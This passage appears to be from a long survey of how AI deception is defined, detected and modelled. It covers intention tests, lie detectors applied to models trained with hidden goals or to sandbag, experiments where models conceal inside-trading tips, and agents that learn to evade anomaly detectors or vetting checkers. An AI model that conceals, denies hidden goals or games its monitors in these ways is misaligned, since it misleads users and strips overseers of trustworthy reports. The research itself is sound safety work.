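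Now suppose that one user in five falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender 5 whatever it shows.

| User | Probability | Addictive videos | Opposite of her taste | Opposite of her taste, if she were certain to watch while awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, likes comedy | 40% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Awake, likes drama | 40% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

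Fixing the outcome only where the user is awake is enough to make the two policies equal. The minimal set therefore leaves out the settings where she is asleep, so the recommender doesn't intend a sleeping user to "watch". An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite answer because it requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible. Under that definition, the recommender would intend her to watch only when she is asleep, an outcome it can't bring about.

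The set of intended outcomes has to be minimal for a similar reason. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. Keeping the money would be as attractive only if all three outcomes were fixed regardless of what she did, so the test has to allow sets of outcomes. But she also ends up on the charity's mailing list, and the inequality would still hold if an auditor added that to the set. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes this side effect. Leturc and Bonnet's logic has no such requirement, which lets side effects back into their definition of manipulation.

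Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If the outcome would have happened under the alternative policy too, fixing it there would change nothing, and the setting would drop out of the minimal set. An agent therefore can't intend something it thinks it can't influence. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His driving caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Since only the agent's own model matters, the seller who tries the inspection line on a mechanic he takes for a novice intends to mislead the mechanic, even though he fails.

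### Reading intention from behaviour

An auditor can't look up a trained system's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. The auditor holds the outcome fixed and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the system responds to every change in its environment with the best available policy, and keeps its old policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative.

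The assumption about ties matters in the recommender example. Once the user is certain to watch, every policy earns the same, so the recommender may keep showing addictive videos. An auditor would then see no change and wrongly conclude that it had never been trying to make her watch. Alice is easier to test because watering plants takes effort, so she would stop if the result were guaranteed.

The test also applies to very simple systems. Under it, a thermostat "intends" to warm the room because it stops heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents.

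Researchers have applied a test of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In those experiments, one agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

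Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome was already settled, and checked whether the model's response changed. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple, but stopped if he had already mentioned a banana.

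The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Fixing the outcome had changed its behaviour, so on a naive reading GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, like Louis, who didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach him after all.

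When an auditor intervenes by editing a prompt, the added sentence can do more than hold an outcome fixed. Suppose she tells a sales chatbot that the customer already believes the engine is good, and it stops mentioning the inspection. It may have stopped because the remark no longer served a purpose, or because the new sentence made it consider whether the customer was wrong.

Some systems may have no model of the world. A "model-free" reinforcement learning agent learns which actions tend to earn rewards without learning to predict their effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) nevertheless argues that such agents can have intentions. It relies on a definition that the psychologists Quillien and German tested: an agent intended an outcome if its attitude towards the outcome caused the outcome. The paper treats the agent's reward function as the source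 of that attitude. On this view, a chatbot that learned to mention the inspection because the remark earned it rewards for sales could intend those sales, even if it had no model of why the remark worked.

Starace and colleagues look for intent in the system's design instead. They count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's structure. This is easier to check, because an auditor can read a company's design documents and reward function. But the test could clear a chatbot that discovered the half-truth by trial and error, if its designers wanted only sales.

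### What a language model believes

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack the clear examples of deceptive and honest behaviour they need to test a detector. People infer what an agent believes from its actions by assuming what it wants. A dog usually wants food, so where it looks for food shows where it thinks the food is. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both what it believes and what it wants. If the model only talks, they also have no other actions to compare with its words.

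Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may understand what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see whether it stops whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a chatbot that uses the inspection line might be predicting what the customer will believe, or just repeating something that car sellers often say.

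Role-play adds another difficulty, because many tests of deception give the model a character to play. In one prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation, and a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't lying to her readers. When they asked Gemini who most likely wrote prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

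A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then asked it to stop role-playing and describe itself. It usually still said that it was Qwen, whereas after MASK prompts the same request almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. When the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it readily dropped the act, which suggests that it wasn't merely obeying instructions in the first case. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini that it was Qwen had probably changed its belief, in which case its false answer was sincere.

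Any rule that depends on the speaker's belief has a loophole. A dealer could tell its chatbot that every car on the lot is in excellent condition, and the chatbot would then mislead customers sincerely. To close the loophole, the rule has to treat the dealer as the speaker.

Other researchers have tried to train models whose beliefs they know. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it or learned the answer as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

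Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and checked the models' beliefs by reading their written reasoning. One model believes that the user is female. When it translates her account of a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, but if she asks, it denies knowing her gender. Detectors based on a model's internal activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers prompted the original models to lie. On the trained models, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They acknowledge that this is circular, since a researcher must already have detected the lie somehow to show that a model holds a belief it denies.

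Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results. They leave out intent and look only for statements that a model believes are false. They count a model as believing something in any of three cases:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
- The model says it once the researchers remove whatever gave it a reason to deny it.
- The model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

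Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on a large set of transcripts, mostly of the first kind, and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the models, a detector ranked a random lie above a random honest denial at least 90 per cent of the time. Its worst result was 63 per cent, on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They argue that this model may not have believed, in that context, that it had such a goal. They may be right, since the figure rose to 93 per cent when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But the same circularity arises here, because they had to decide whether to trust the detector or the label.

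Their eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with users on the free tier. It denies to both groups that it has a hidden goal. The detector flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers as lies, but only 2 per cent of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character it adopts with free users may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, an auditor would have to establish the model's beliefs separately for each kind of conversation.

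### Four ways to misread a false statement

We can know that a model said something it believes is false without knowing why it said it. In Shkolnikov's example, a trader tosses coins to decide whether to trade on inside information and whether to deny it, so it does both a quarter of the time by chance. Weighted coins could make this happen more often, but the denial still wouldn't depend on the trade or on what the user would believe.

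Shkolnikov identifies four mistakes that researchers make when they interpret such outputs:

| Mistake | What the researcher assumes | How a sales chatbot could prove her wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report reveals an earlier choice or reason | It makes up its reason for mentioning the inspection when she asks |
| Selection misattribution | The model preferred the answer it gave | It rated the truth as more likely, but the random choice of words produced a falsehood |
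| Utility misattribution | The model preferred the falsehood because misleading someone would pay | It also calls good engines bad, which gains it nothing |
| Emergence misattribution | The model came up with the strategy itself | The dealer's prompt told it what to say |

Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, for all four by measuring the probability each model assigned to the possible answers before it gave one.

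The first experiment was a guessing game. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different secret choices in different runs. Yet when asked later what it had chosen, it gave answers spread across all ten options. When asked repeatedly during a game, it changed its answer, which other researchers had interpreted as a drifting belief. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer about 99.9 per cent of the probability and the drift almost disappeared, so they could stick to a secret choice if there was one. An auditor who asks a chatbot why it mentioned the inspection therefore can't assume that the reason it gives existed before she asked.

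In the second experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a log of equipment faults. The usual settings for choosing words allowed a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about a fifth of the answers were false, including some where the model had rated the true answer as more likely.

The stock-trading experiment tested whether the models were sensitive to what the recipient knew. The model plays Alpha, a program that has bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. In one version of the prompt, she knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other, she has already seen the tip. Nothing Alpha says affects its profits in either version. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy hadn't seen it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

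The differences behind these averages depended heavily on the wording of the question. When "no" was the answer that concealed the tip, the differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When Shkolnikov reversed the question so that "yes" concealed it, they fell to 8 and 1. Amy's ignorance may have made the models more inclined to say "no" as well as more inclined to conceal. Qwen's 1-point difference is weak evidence of any general tendency to mislead people who can be misled.

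The results also don't establish that the models were trying to affect what Amy believed. A follow-up experiment on her beliefs was inconclusive, partly because the models didn't reliably register how much she knew. To apply Ward and colleagues' test, a researcher would tell the model that Amy will remain ignorant whatever it reports, instead of telling it that she already knows. If the model then admitted to the tip, it had been concealing the tip to keep her ignorant.

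Shkolnikov also tried to test whether the models concealed the tip more when doing so was profitable, but the models failed checks on whether they had understood the payoffs. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose it the profits, though by less than when concealment protected them. With "no" as the concealing answer, the increase for Gemma was 12 points when concealment protected the profits and 3 when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The instruction may have prompted the models to imitate a dishonest trader rather than calculate which answer would be more profitable.

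The last experiment tested where the strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha the goal of protecting its profits and told it that naming a secret source would forfeit them. Another added an instruction to attribute the trade to public analysis. The added instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealment by about 48 points and Qwen's by about 24. So giving the models a goal and a reason to conceal did not have the same effect as giving them the strategy, although they may still be able to work out such strategies themselves. Where a strategy came from matters for deciding whom to blame, since a dealer who puts a half-truth in the prompt can't plausibly blame the chatbot for using it.

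### Judging the effect alone

A drafter could avoid all these problems by leaving the speaker's beliefs and intentions out of the rule. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whatever the cause. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, also leaves out intent and acknowledges that its definition is broader than the one ordinarily used for people.

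Shi and colleagues imagine a chatbot telling a user that a supplement has "strong clinical evidence" for treating anxiety. The chatbot may have no accurate information and be producing a plausible sentence. It may have seen the negative evidence but learned in training that users reward agreement. Or it may have a goal that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The user is equally misled in each case, and an auditor who has only the transcript can't tell the cases apart. A rule based on effects lets the auditor act without knowing which explanation is correct.

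A definition based on the beliefs produced in others also covers the seller who doesn't care what his customers conclude and the chatbot that picked up a misleading phrase in training. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that if liability depends on intention, and AI doesn't have intentions as people do, a company might avoid liability by using an AI program. They propose objective standards instead. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree that the law has to abandon intention as a test. They point to experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when a particular area of law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

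The main problem with judging effects alone is that honest mistakes become violations. A mechanic who examines an engine carefully but misses a hidden crack would break the rule by telling the buyer it is sound. So would a chatbot that repeats an error in a manufacturer's data sheet, or one that gives an accurate explanation too technical for the customer to follow. Steffi would break it with her innocent remark about Lewis. Shi and colleagues' word "systematically" might excuse Steffi and the mechanic, whose mistakes happen once, but not the chatbot that repeats the manufacturer's error to thousands of customers. It is reasonable to require the chatbot's company to correct the error, but not to call the company a deceiver. If the penalties were severe, the chatbot might stop answering questions about engines.

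Ignoring the cause also makes it harder to choose a remedy. Shi and colleagues note that better training signals can reduce falsehoods that arise as side effects of training, while a system that misleads people to achieve a goal may need limits on its objectives. Smith and colleagues make the related point that developers can measure flattery and train it away without deciding whether the model intends to deceive. A model that deceives strategically, however, might behave well during those measurements. A rule based on effects would also not prohibit a model's failed attempt to mislead its developers, even though they would have good reason to worry about it.

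*AI Deception* leaves intention out of its definition but keeps the speaker's belief, which an auditor would still have to establish. The survey also proposes three signs that a false statement is deception rather than a random error: it becomes more likely when it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it affects what listeners believe and do. The first sign resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, since both depend on whether the system's behaviour changes with what it stands to gain.

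A drafter could use an AI system's effects to decide when a company must correct it, and use evidence of this kind of sensitivity to decide how severely to treat it. To protect honest speakers, she could also excuse anyone who took reasonable care to find out the truth and to consider what the listener would conclude. This would excuse the mechanic who missed the crack, but not the seller who mentions the inspection to everyone, because he could easily have predicted what most buyers would think.

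## Modelling the listener: nested beliefs and limited reasoning

A seller who takes reasonable care to consider what a buyer will conclude has to predict her conclusion before he speaks. People do this without much thought, but a sales program needs a model of the listener, whether an engineer writes it or the program learns it. The model has to cover at least five things:

- What she has observed. She heard the remark about the inspection but hasn't seen the garage's report.
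- What she believed beforehand. She was 70 per cent sure of the engine and assumed that inspections cover the whole car.
- How she changes her mind. Credulous, sceptical and revising listeners can react differently to the same words.
- What she thinks the speaker wants.
- How many steps of "he thinks that I think" she can follow.

Her view of the seller's motives can be enough to stop the half-truth from misleading her. The remark raised her confidence in the engine from 70 to 92 per cent because she thought that good engines always pass and failing ones pass one time in five. Suppose she also thinks that a seller with a good engine would usually praise the engine itself and mention the inspection only one time in five, while a seller with a failing engine would mention a pass whenever he had one. The chance of hearing the remark is then 0.2 whether the engine is good (1 × 0.2) or failing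 (0.2 × 1), so her confidence stays at 70 per cent.

### Interactive decision processes

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the whole state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time. In 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this to several agents by making each agent's state include a model of the other. The result is an interactive POMDP, or IPOMDP. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, write it roughly like this:

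state for an agent at level k = (world, type of the other agent at level k − 1)

type = (persona, beliefs)

The persona covers what the other agent wants and can perceive. Its beliefs may concern the first agent's type at level k − 2, and so on down to level −1, where an agent reacts to events without modelling anybody. When one agent sees the other act, it updates by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × probability that this type would act this way

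To find the last factor, the agent has to work out what each type would do by solving the other agent's planning problem as well as its own. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) give the number of planning problems as M to the power k for M candidate models and k levels, or 1,000 for ten models and three levels. They also cite an estimate that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average.

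An agent can only model agents that reason less deeply than it does, because a model of an equal or deeper reasoner would have to contain a model of itself. It therefore cannot work out what a deeper reasoner is doing to it.

### A buyer who feigns indifference

In a simple example, the buyer of a car is the speaker and the seller is the listener. The seller can ask £5,500 or £3,500. The car is worth £6,000 to a keen buyer and £4,000 to a lukewarm one, and 75 per cent of buyers are keen. An open buyer behaves as she feels, without thinking about the seller's reasoning. She shrugs at the car one time in ten if she is keen and eight times in ten if she is lukewarm.

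A trusting seller assumes that every buyer is open. After a shrug, his probability that she is keen is:

0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

A lukewarm buyer would refuse to pay £5,500, so asking that much would earn the seller about £1,500 on average. Either kind of buyer would pay £3,500, so he asks for that.

A shrewd buyer works this out beforehand and always shrugs. If she is keen, shrugging gets her a £6,000 car for £3,500. If she is lukewarm, showing interest would make the seller ask more than the car is worth to her.

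A wary seller assumes that buyers are shrewd and expects them all to shrug, so he learns nothing when one does. He stays 75 per cent sure that she is keen and asks £5,500, which earns him £4,125 on average.

| Seller | Level | What he assumes about buyers | How sure he is, after a shrug, that she is keen | What he asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0 | They behave as they feel | 27% | £3,500 |
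| Wary | 2 | They shrug to lower the price | 75% | £5,500 |

When a keen buyer shrugs, she misleads a trusting seller but has no effect on a wary one. She has to know how deeply the seller reasons before she can tell whether shrugging would break a rule against producing false beliefs.

In the 2023 paper, Alon and colleagues simulate a longer version. A seller watches a buyer walk to an apple or an orange and eat it, then prices both fruits for a second sale. If she walks eight steps for an apple, a trusting seller infers that apples are worth at least eight to her and charges almost eight. A shrewd buyer who loves oranges therefore eats a nearby apple she doesn't want, so that the trusting seller will sell her an orange cheaply. A wary seller expects a shrewd buyer to choose a nearby apple whichever fruit she prefers, so he ignores that choice and prices the two fruits equally. A buyer who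 reasons one level deeper than the wary seller has little room for further tricks, so the benefits of deeper reasoning seem to level off in this game.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

The 2024 paper by Alon and colleagues gives a test for false belief that needs only the listener's probabilities. The listener has a false belief about the speaker if he considers some wrong type at least as likely as her true one. The trusting seller assigns a probability of 73 per cent to "lukewarm" and 27 per cent to "keen", so if the buyer is in fact keen, she has given him a false belief.

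This test is easy to compute but rather crude. Under it, a listener who is exactly undecided between two types counts as having a false belief, although he is only ignorant. The test also takes no account of what he believed earlier. If a drafter applied it to the state of the engine, the car buyer who starts out 70 per cent sure that the engine is failing would have a false belief before the seller said anything. The drafter would therefore have to add a comparison with her earlier belief.

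Alon and colleagues measure the effect on behaviour by comparing what the listener earns with what a listener two levels deeper would have earned. The trusting seller gets £3,500 from a keen buyer, and a wary seller would have got £5,500, so her shrug cost him £2,000. He can't calculate this loss himself, because he can't reason like a wary seller. The paper therefore uses the gap between what the listener earns and what he expected to earn instead. For the trusting seller that gap is zero, since he expected £3,500 and received it. This second measure can only detect deception if the listener eventually earns less than he expected.

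That does happen in the ultimatum game that Alon and colleagues simulate. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if she refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. Some start low and raise their offers when she refuses, up to a limit. Others make random offers, and she does best to accept anything from them, since refusing doesn't affect the next offer. A sender who reasons one level deeper than the receiver opens with a fairly high offer, which persuades her that he is random, and then cuts his offers sharply. She doesn't change her mind, because a random sender is as likely to make one sequence of offers as any other. Depending on his type, the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than she expects.

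Alon and colleagues then give the receiver an anomaly detector, and call the resulting model ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). She simulates how each type she knows would behave and compares the results with what she observes in two ways. First, she compresses the actual offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and checks whether they shrink about as much as the simulated offers do. Repetitive offers shrink too much to be random. Second, she checks whether her total earnings fall within the range she would expect from that type. If no known type passes both tests, she concludes that she cannot model the sender and refuses every later offer, even though this reduces her own earnings.

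The sender knows about the detector and can predict when it will go off. He still pretends to be random, but now has to vary his offers and keep their total high enough. With one pair of settings, the ratio of his earnings to hers fell by more than 40 per cent.

A fairer split can still leave the receiver worse off. Against one kind of deceptive sender, some detector settings cut her reward to less than half of what she would get without a detector. Strict settings also make her break off dealings with senders who really are random and can't respond to the threat. Alon and colleagues admit that no single setting is best against every sender, and that the detector encourages the deceiver to learn a better disguise.

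The result is neater in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who knows which of two payoff tables applies acts as if it were the other one, and an opponent who reasons shallowly believes the bluff. An opponent who reasons more deeply recognises it and wins two points a round. Once the bluffer has a detector, her opponent's odd choices trigger it, and she switches to the move with the best worst case, which is also the truthful one. Both players then score zero.

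The detector could protect a customer from a more capable sales program without a theory of the program's strategy. But an alarm is poor evidence that the program has broken a rule, because it shows only that the program behaves unlike any speaker the customer knows.

### Listeners who miss conclusions

A listener may reason shallowly about other minds, and she may also miss what follows from what she has read, like the buyer given forty pages of test results. The logic of Sakama and colleagues cannot describe a listener who misses such implications, because its agents believe everything that their beliefs imply.

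*A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by separating two kinds of belief. Each agent has a belief base, a list of statements. An agent explicitly believes what is on the list (written △) and implicitly believes whatever follows from it. The planner is a machine that can draw every conclusion, talking to a person who is assumed to have only explicit beliefs. The buyer can then have all forty pages in her belief base but not "the engine is failing", and the seller can know this.

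The separation solves the problem of the document but creates the opposite one. If the buyer's list contains "the car passed" and "if it passed, it is sound", it still doesn't contain "it is sound", so the original half-truth would have no effect on her. The modeller has to add her inferences by hand, for example as △_b passed → △_b sound. Fernandez Davila and colleagues do this in their example, where a person who believes that a sport has one level of danger also believes that it doesn't have another. Their logic can therefore represent a buyer with any level of reasoning ability, but someone has to find out which inferences she makes.

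In that example, an artificial assistant helps a woman choose among eight sports. She wants one that is on land, of medium intensity and not purely indoors. If the sport is expensive, she also wants to be able to play it both alone and in a team. The assistant may state only what it believes, must mention a sport's danger before its other features, and may call a sport ideal only after giving her enough facts to justify the choice. It finds a plan with six statements. It tells her that tennis is moderately dangerous, on land, of medium intensity, playable indoors or out, and playable alone or in a team, and then that tennis is ideal for her.

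Everything the assistant says is true according to the paper's table of sports. But the table also lists tennis as expensive, which the assistant never mentions, and football meets all her wishes at a lower cost. An assistant that works for a tennis club could choose this plan without breaking the ban on saying what it disbelieves.

The framework also makes planning much easier. Whether a plan exists is undecidable for the general acts that Achilleos studied, but here a computer only has to guess a plan and check it with a single call to a solver for NP problems. Because the listener only adds beliefs to her list, repeating a statement changes nothing, and no plan needs more steps than there are statements available. However, the framework is limited to a listener who never withdraws a belief and is assumed to trust whatever the machine says.

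*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) adds the other limit, on reasoning about minds, to a logic of lying. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and the paper defines its order as the number of times a person can switch to someone else's perspective. In the paper's example, one agent believes p and lies to another by saying, "I don't believe p." A listener of order zero can't reason about the speaker's beliefs, so she ignores the statement.

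Suppose the car seller says, "I don't believe the engine is failing." Under that treatment, he hasn't deceived a buyer of order zero about anything. But Top and colleagues also describe listeners who drop from a statement any belief operators they can't handle. Such a buyer would presumably be left with "the engine isn't failing", which is false, so the seller would have deceived her about the engine. The second treatment seems closer to how customers hear such remarks, and a drafter who chose the first would excuse the seller.

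### How well language models track beliefs

A chatbot usually has no hand-written model of its listener, so its compliance with a belief-based rule depends on what it learned in training. Psychologists test children with false-belief stories, in which someone moves an object while a character is away and the child has to say where the character will look for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do, but GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes to the stories. For example, when the popcorn in a story was in a transparent bag labelled "chocolate", GPT-3.5 could miss that the character would see the popcorn.

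Frontier models now match human performance on many tests of this kind, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but simple changes to a test's format can still make them fail.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question with many nested beliefs can still be easy to answer. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" names four people, but if all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake is. The paper therefore counts how many separate events a person needs to track to answer. By this count, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in an older benchmark, Hi-ToM, required tracking four events.

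You, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that do need the full number. These are the percentages that models answered correctly when asked directly:

| Order of belief | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Average of four frontier models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot where they couldn't reread the stories, they got a third of the questions right overall and about 9 per cent of the fourth- and fifth-order ones.

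Most rules against deception require only the first two orders of belief: what the buyer believes about the engine, and what she believes the seller believes. GPT-6 Sol's 62 per cent on the second order is low for a program that is supposed to avoid misleading people about its own beliefs. In the paper's remedy, a language model reads the story once and records who saw what, and who knew they saw it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer. On the written stories, this raised the four models' average to 76.6 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for other prompting methods. An auditor could also inspect the record to see why the system predicted that a buyer would believe something.

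*Agentic Large Language Models* also notes that models which correctly predict someone's mental state do not always act accordingly. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested how models act by giving six of them goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a room when it isn't. The models could not talk to the characters. They had to move objects and send people in and out of rooms so that each character saw only what suited the goal.

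GPT-5, from 2025, succeeded in about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, but it is weak reassurance. People showed the same gap, and Slater and colleagues explain that false beliefs are harder to produce because the planner has to hide things as well as show them. The result does not suggest that the models were reluctant to deceive, and a more capable model could close the gap.

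### When the model of the listener is wrong

A wrong model of the listener leads to two kinds of mistake. A sales program that takes a novice for a mechanic will mislead her by telling her about the inspection, while one that takes a mechanic for a novice will withhold a true and useful remark from him.

Even a good model can often make the first mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 customers are mechanics, the rest are novices, and the program classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It mentions the inspection to 95 mechanics and 45 novices, so it misleads almost a third of the people who hear the remark, while withholding it from only five mechanics. A regulator who looked only at the program's 95 per cent accuracy would miss how often the remark misleads.

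The program could avoid both mistakes by saying, "It passed its inspection, which covered only the brakes." Neither a novice nor a mechanic is likely to draw a false conclusion from that. If the program chooses words that work for every plausible listener, it depends less on guessing who she is. But a speaker who tries to prevent every possible misunderstanding will produce an explanation too long to follow, so the drafter still has to choose a reference listener, as consumer law does with its average consumer.

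A listener can also credit others with too much depth. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result. The wary car seller makes the same mistake. If an open buyer shrugs because she is lukewarm about the car, he remains 75 per cent sure that she is keen, asks £5,500, and loses a sale at £3,500. By the 2024 paper's test he has a false belief about her, although she behaved as she felt. A rule that held her responsible for that belief would forbid honest behaviour because the listener was suspicious.

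For ordinary customers, the opposite error of assuming too much suspicion is probably more dangerous. Top and colleagues cite the psychologist Timothy Levine's theory that people assume others are telling the truth unless something triggers suspicion. A program that modelled its customers as wary enough to see through a half-truth would approve remarks that deceive most of them.

### The same model serves the deceiver

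The shrewd buyer needed to know how a shrug would change the seller's beliefs, and a scrupulous buyer would need to know the same thing to avoid misleading him. Similarly, if an engineer removed the rule that the sports assistant may say only what it believes, the same search would find lies that steer the woman towards a sport. Slater and colleagues note that an assistant or a teacher needs the ability their test measured, and that a manipulator could use it too.

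There is some evidence that the ability alone encourages its misuse. Alon and colleagues cite an experiment in which children who learned theory-of-mind skills began to "deceive constantly". Their simulated buyers also deceived without being programmed to, because they gained from it. Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind produces deception when combined with a conflict of interest. That fits the car sale, where a seller whose pay depended on the buyer's satisfaction a year later could use the same insight to explain the inspection properly.

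Keeping such models out of AI systems would therefore be a poor safeguard. A chatbot that couldn't predict what its listeners would conclude would mislead them by accident, as Steffi misled Paul about the talk on Lewis, and it couldn't follow a belief-based rule. Language models also already have much of this ability. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which sensitivity to what others know increased with model size.

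A company could instead put the listener model in a separate checker that vetoes misleading remarks and isn't rewarded for sales. The sales program would still have an incentive to deceive. If it can test remarks on the checker or learn from its vetoes, it can find remarks that mislead customers in ways the checker fails to predict, much as the sender in the ultimatum game learned to make offers that looked random to gzip.

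## Training against false beliefs in the listener

A checker that vetoes misleading remarks doesn't remove the sales program's incentive to make them. A trainer could instead measure the listener's false beliefs and lower the program's reward accordingly. The people who rate an AI system's work are also listeners. Their beliefs already affect its training and can teach it to mislead.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

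Many companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a program infers from their choices how much they value each kind of output, and the model learns to produce what they seem to value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators cannot see everything the system did. For example, a customer who rates a car-sales chatbot at the end of a chat has not seen the car's engine.

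Each trace has a return, G, which is the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own standards. In the usual model, the probability that she prefers trace s to trace t is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(t))))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better trace. If she sees both traces in full, enough of her comparisons determine the difference between any two returns. The returns are then known up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

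An evaluator who sees only an observation o, such as a log file or a transcript, has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues give her a belief function, B(t | o), which is the probability she assigns to trace t when she sees o. Her beliefs need not result from correct reasoning. She values what she sees at the average return of the traces that she thinks may lie behind it:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all t of B(t | o(s)) × G(t)

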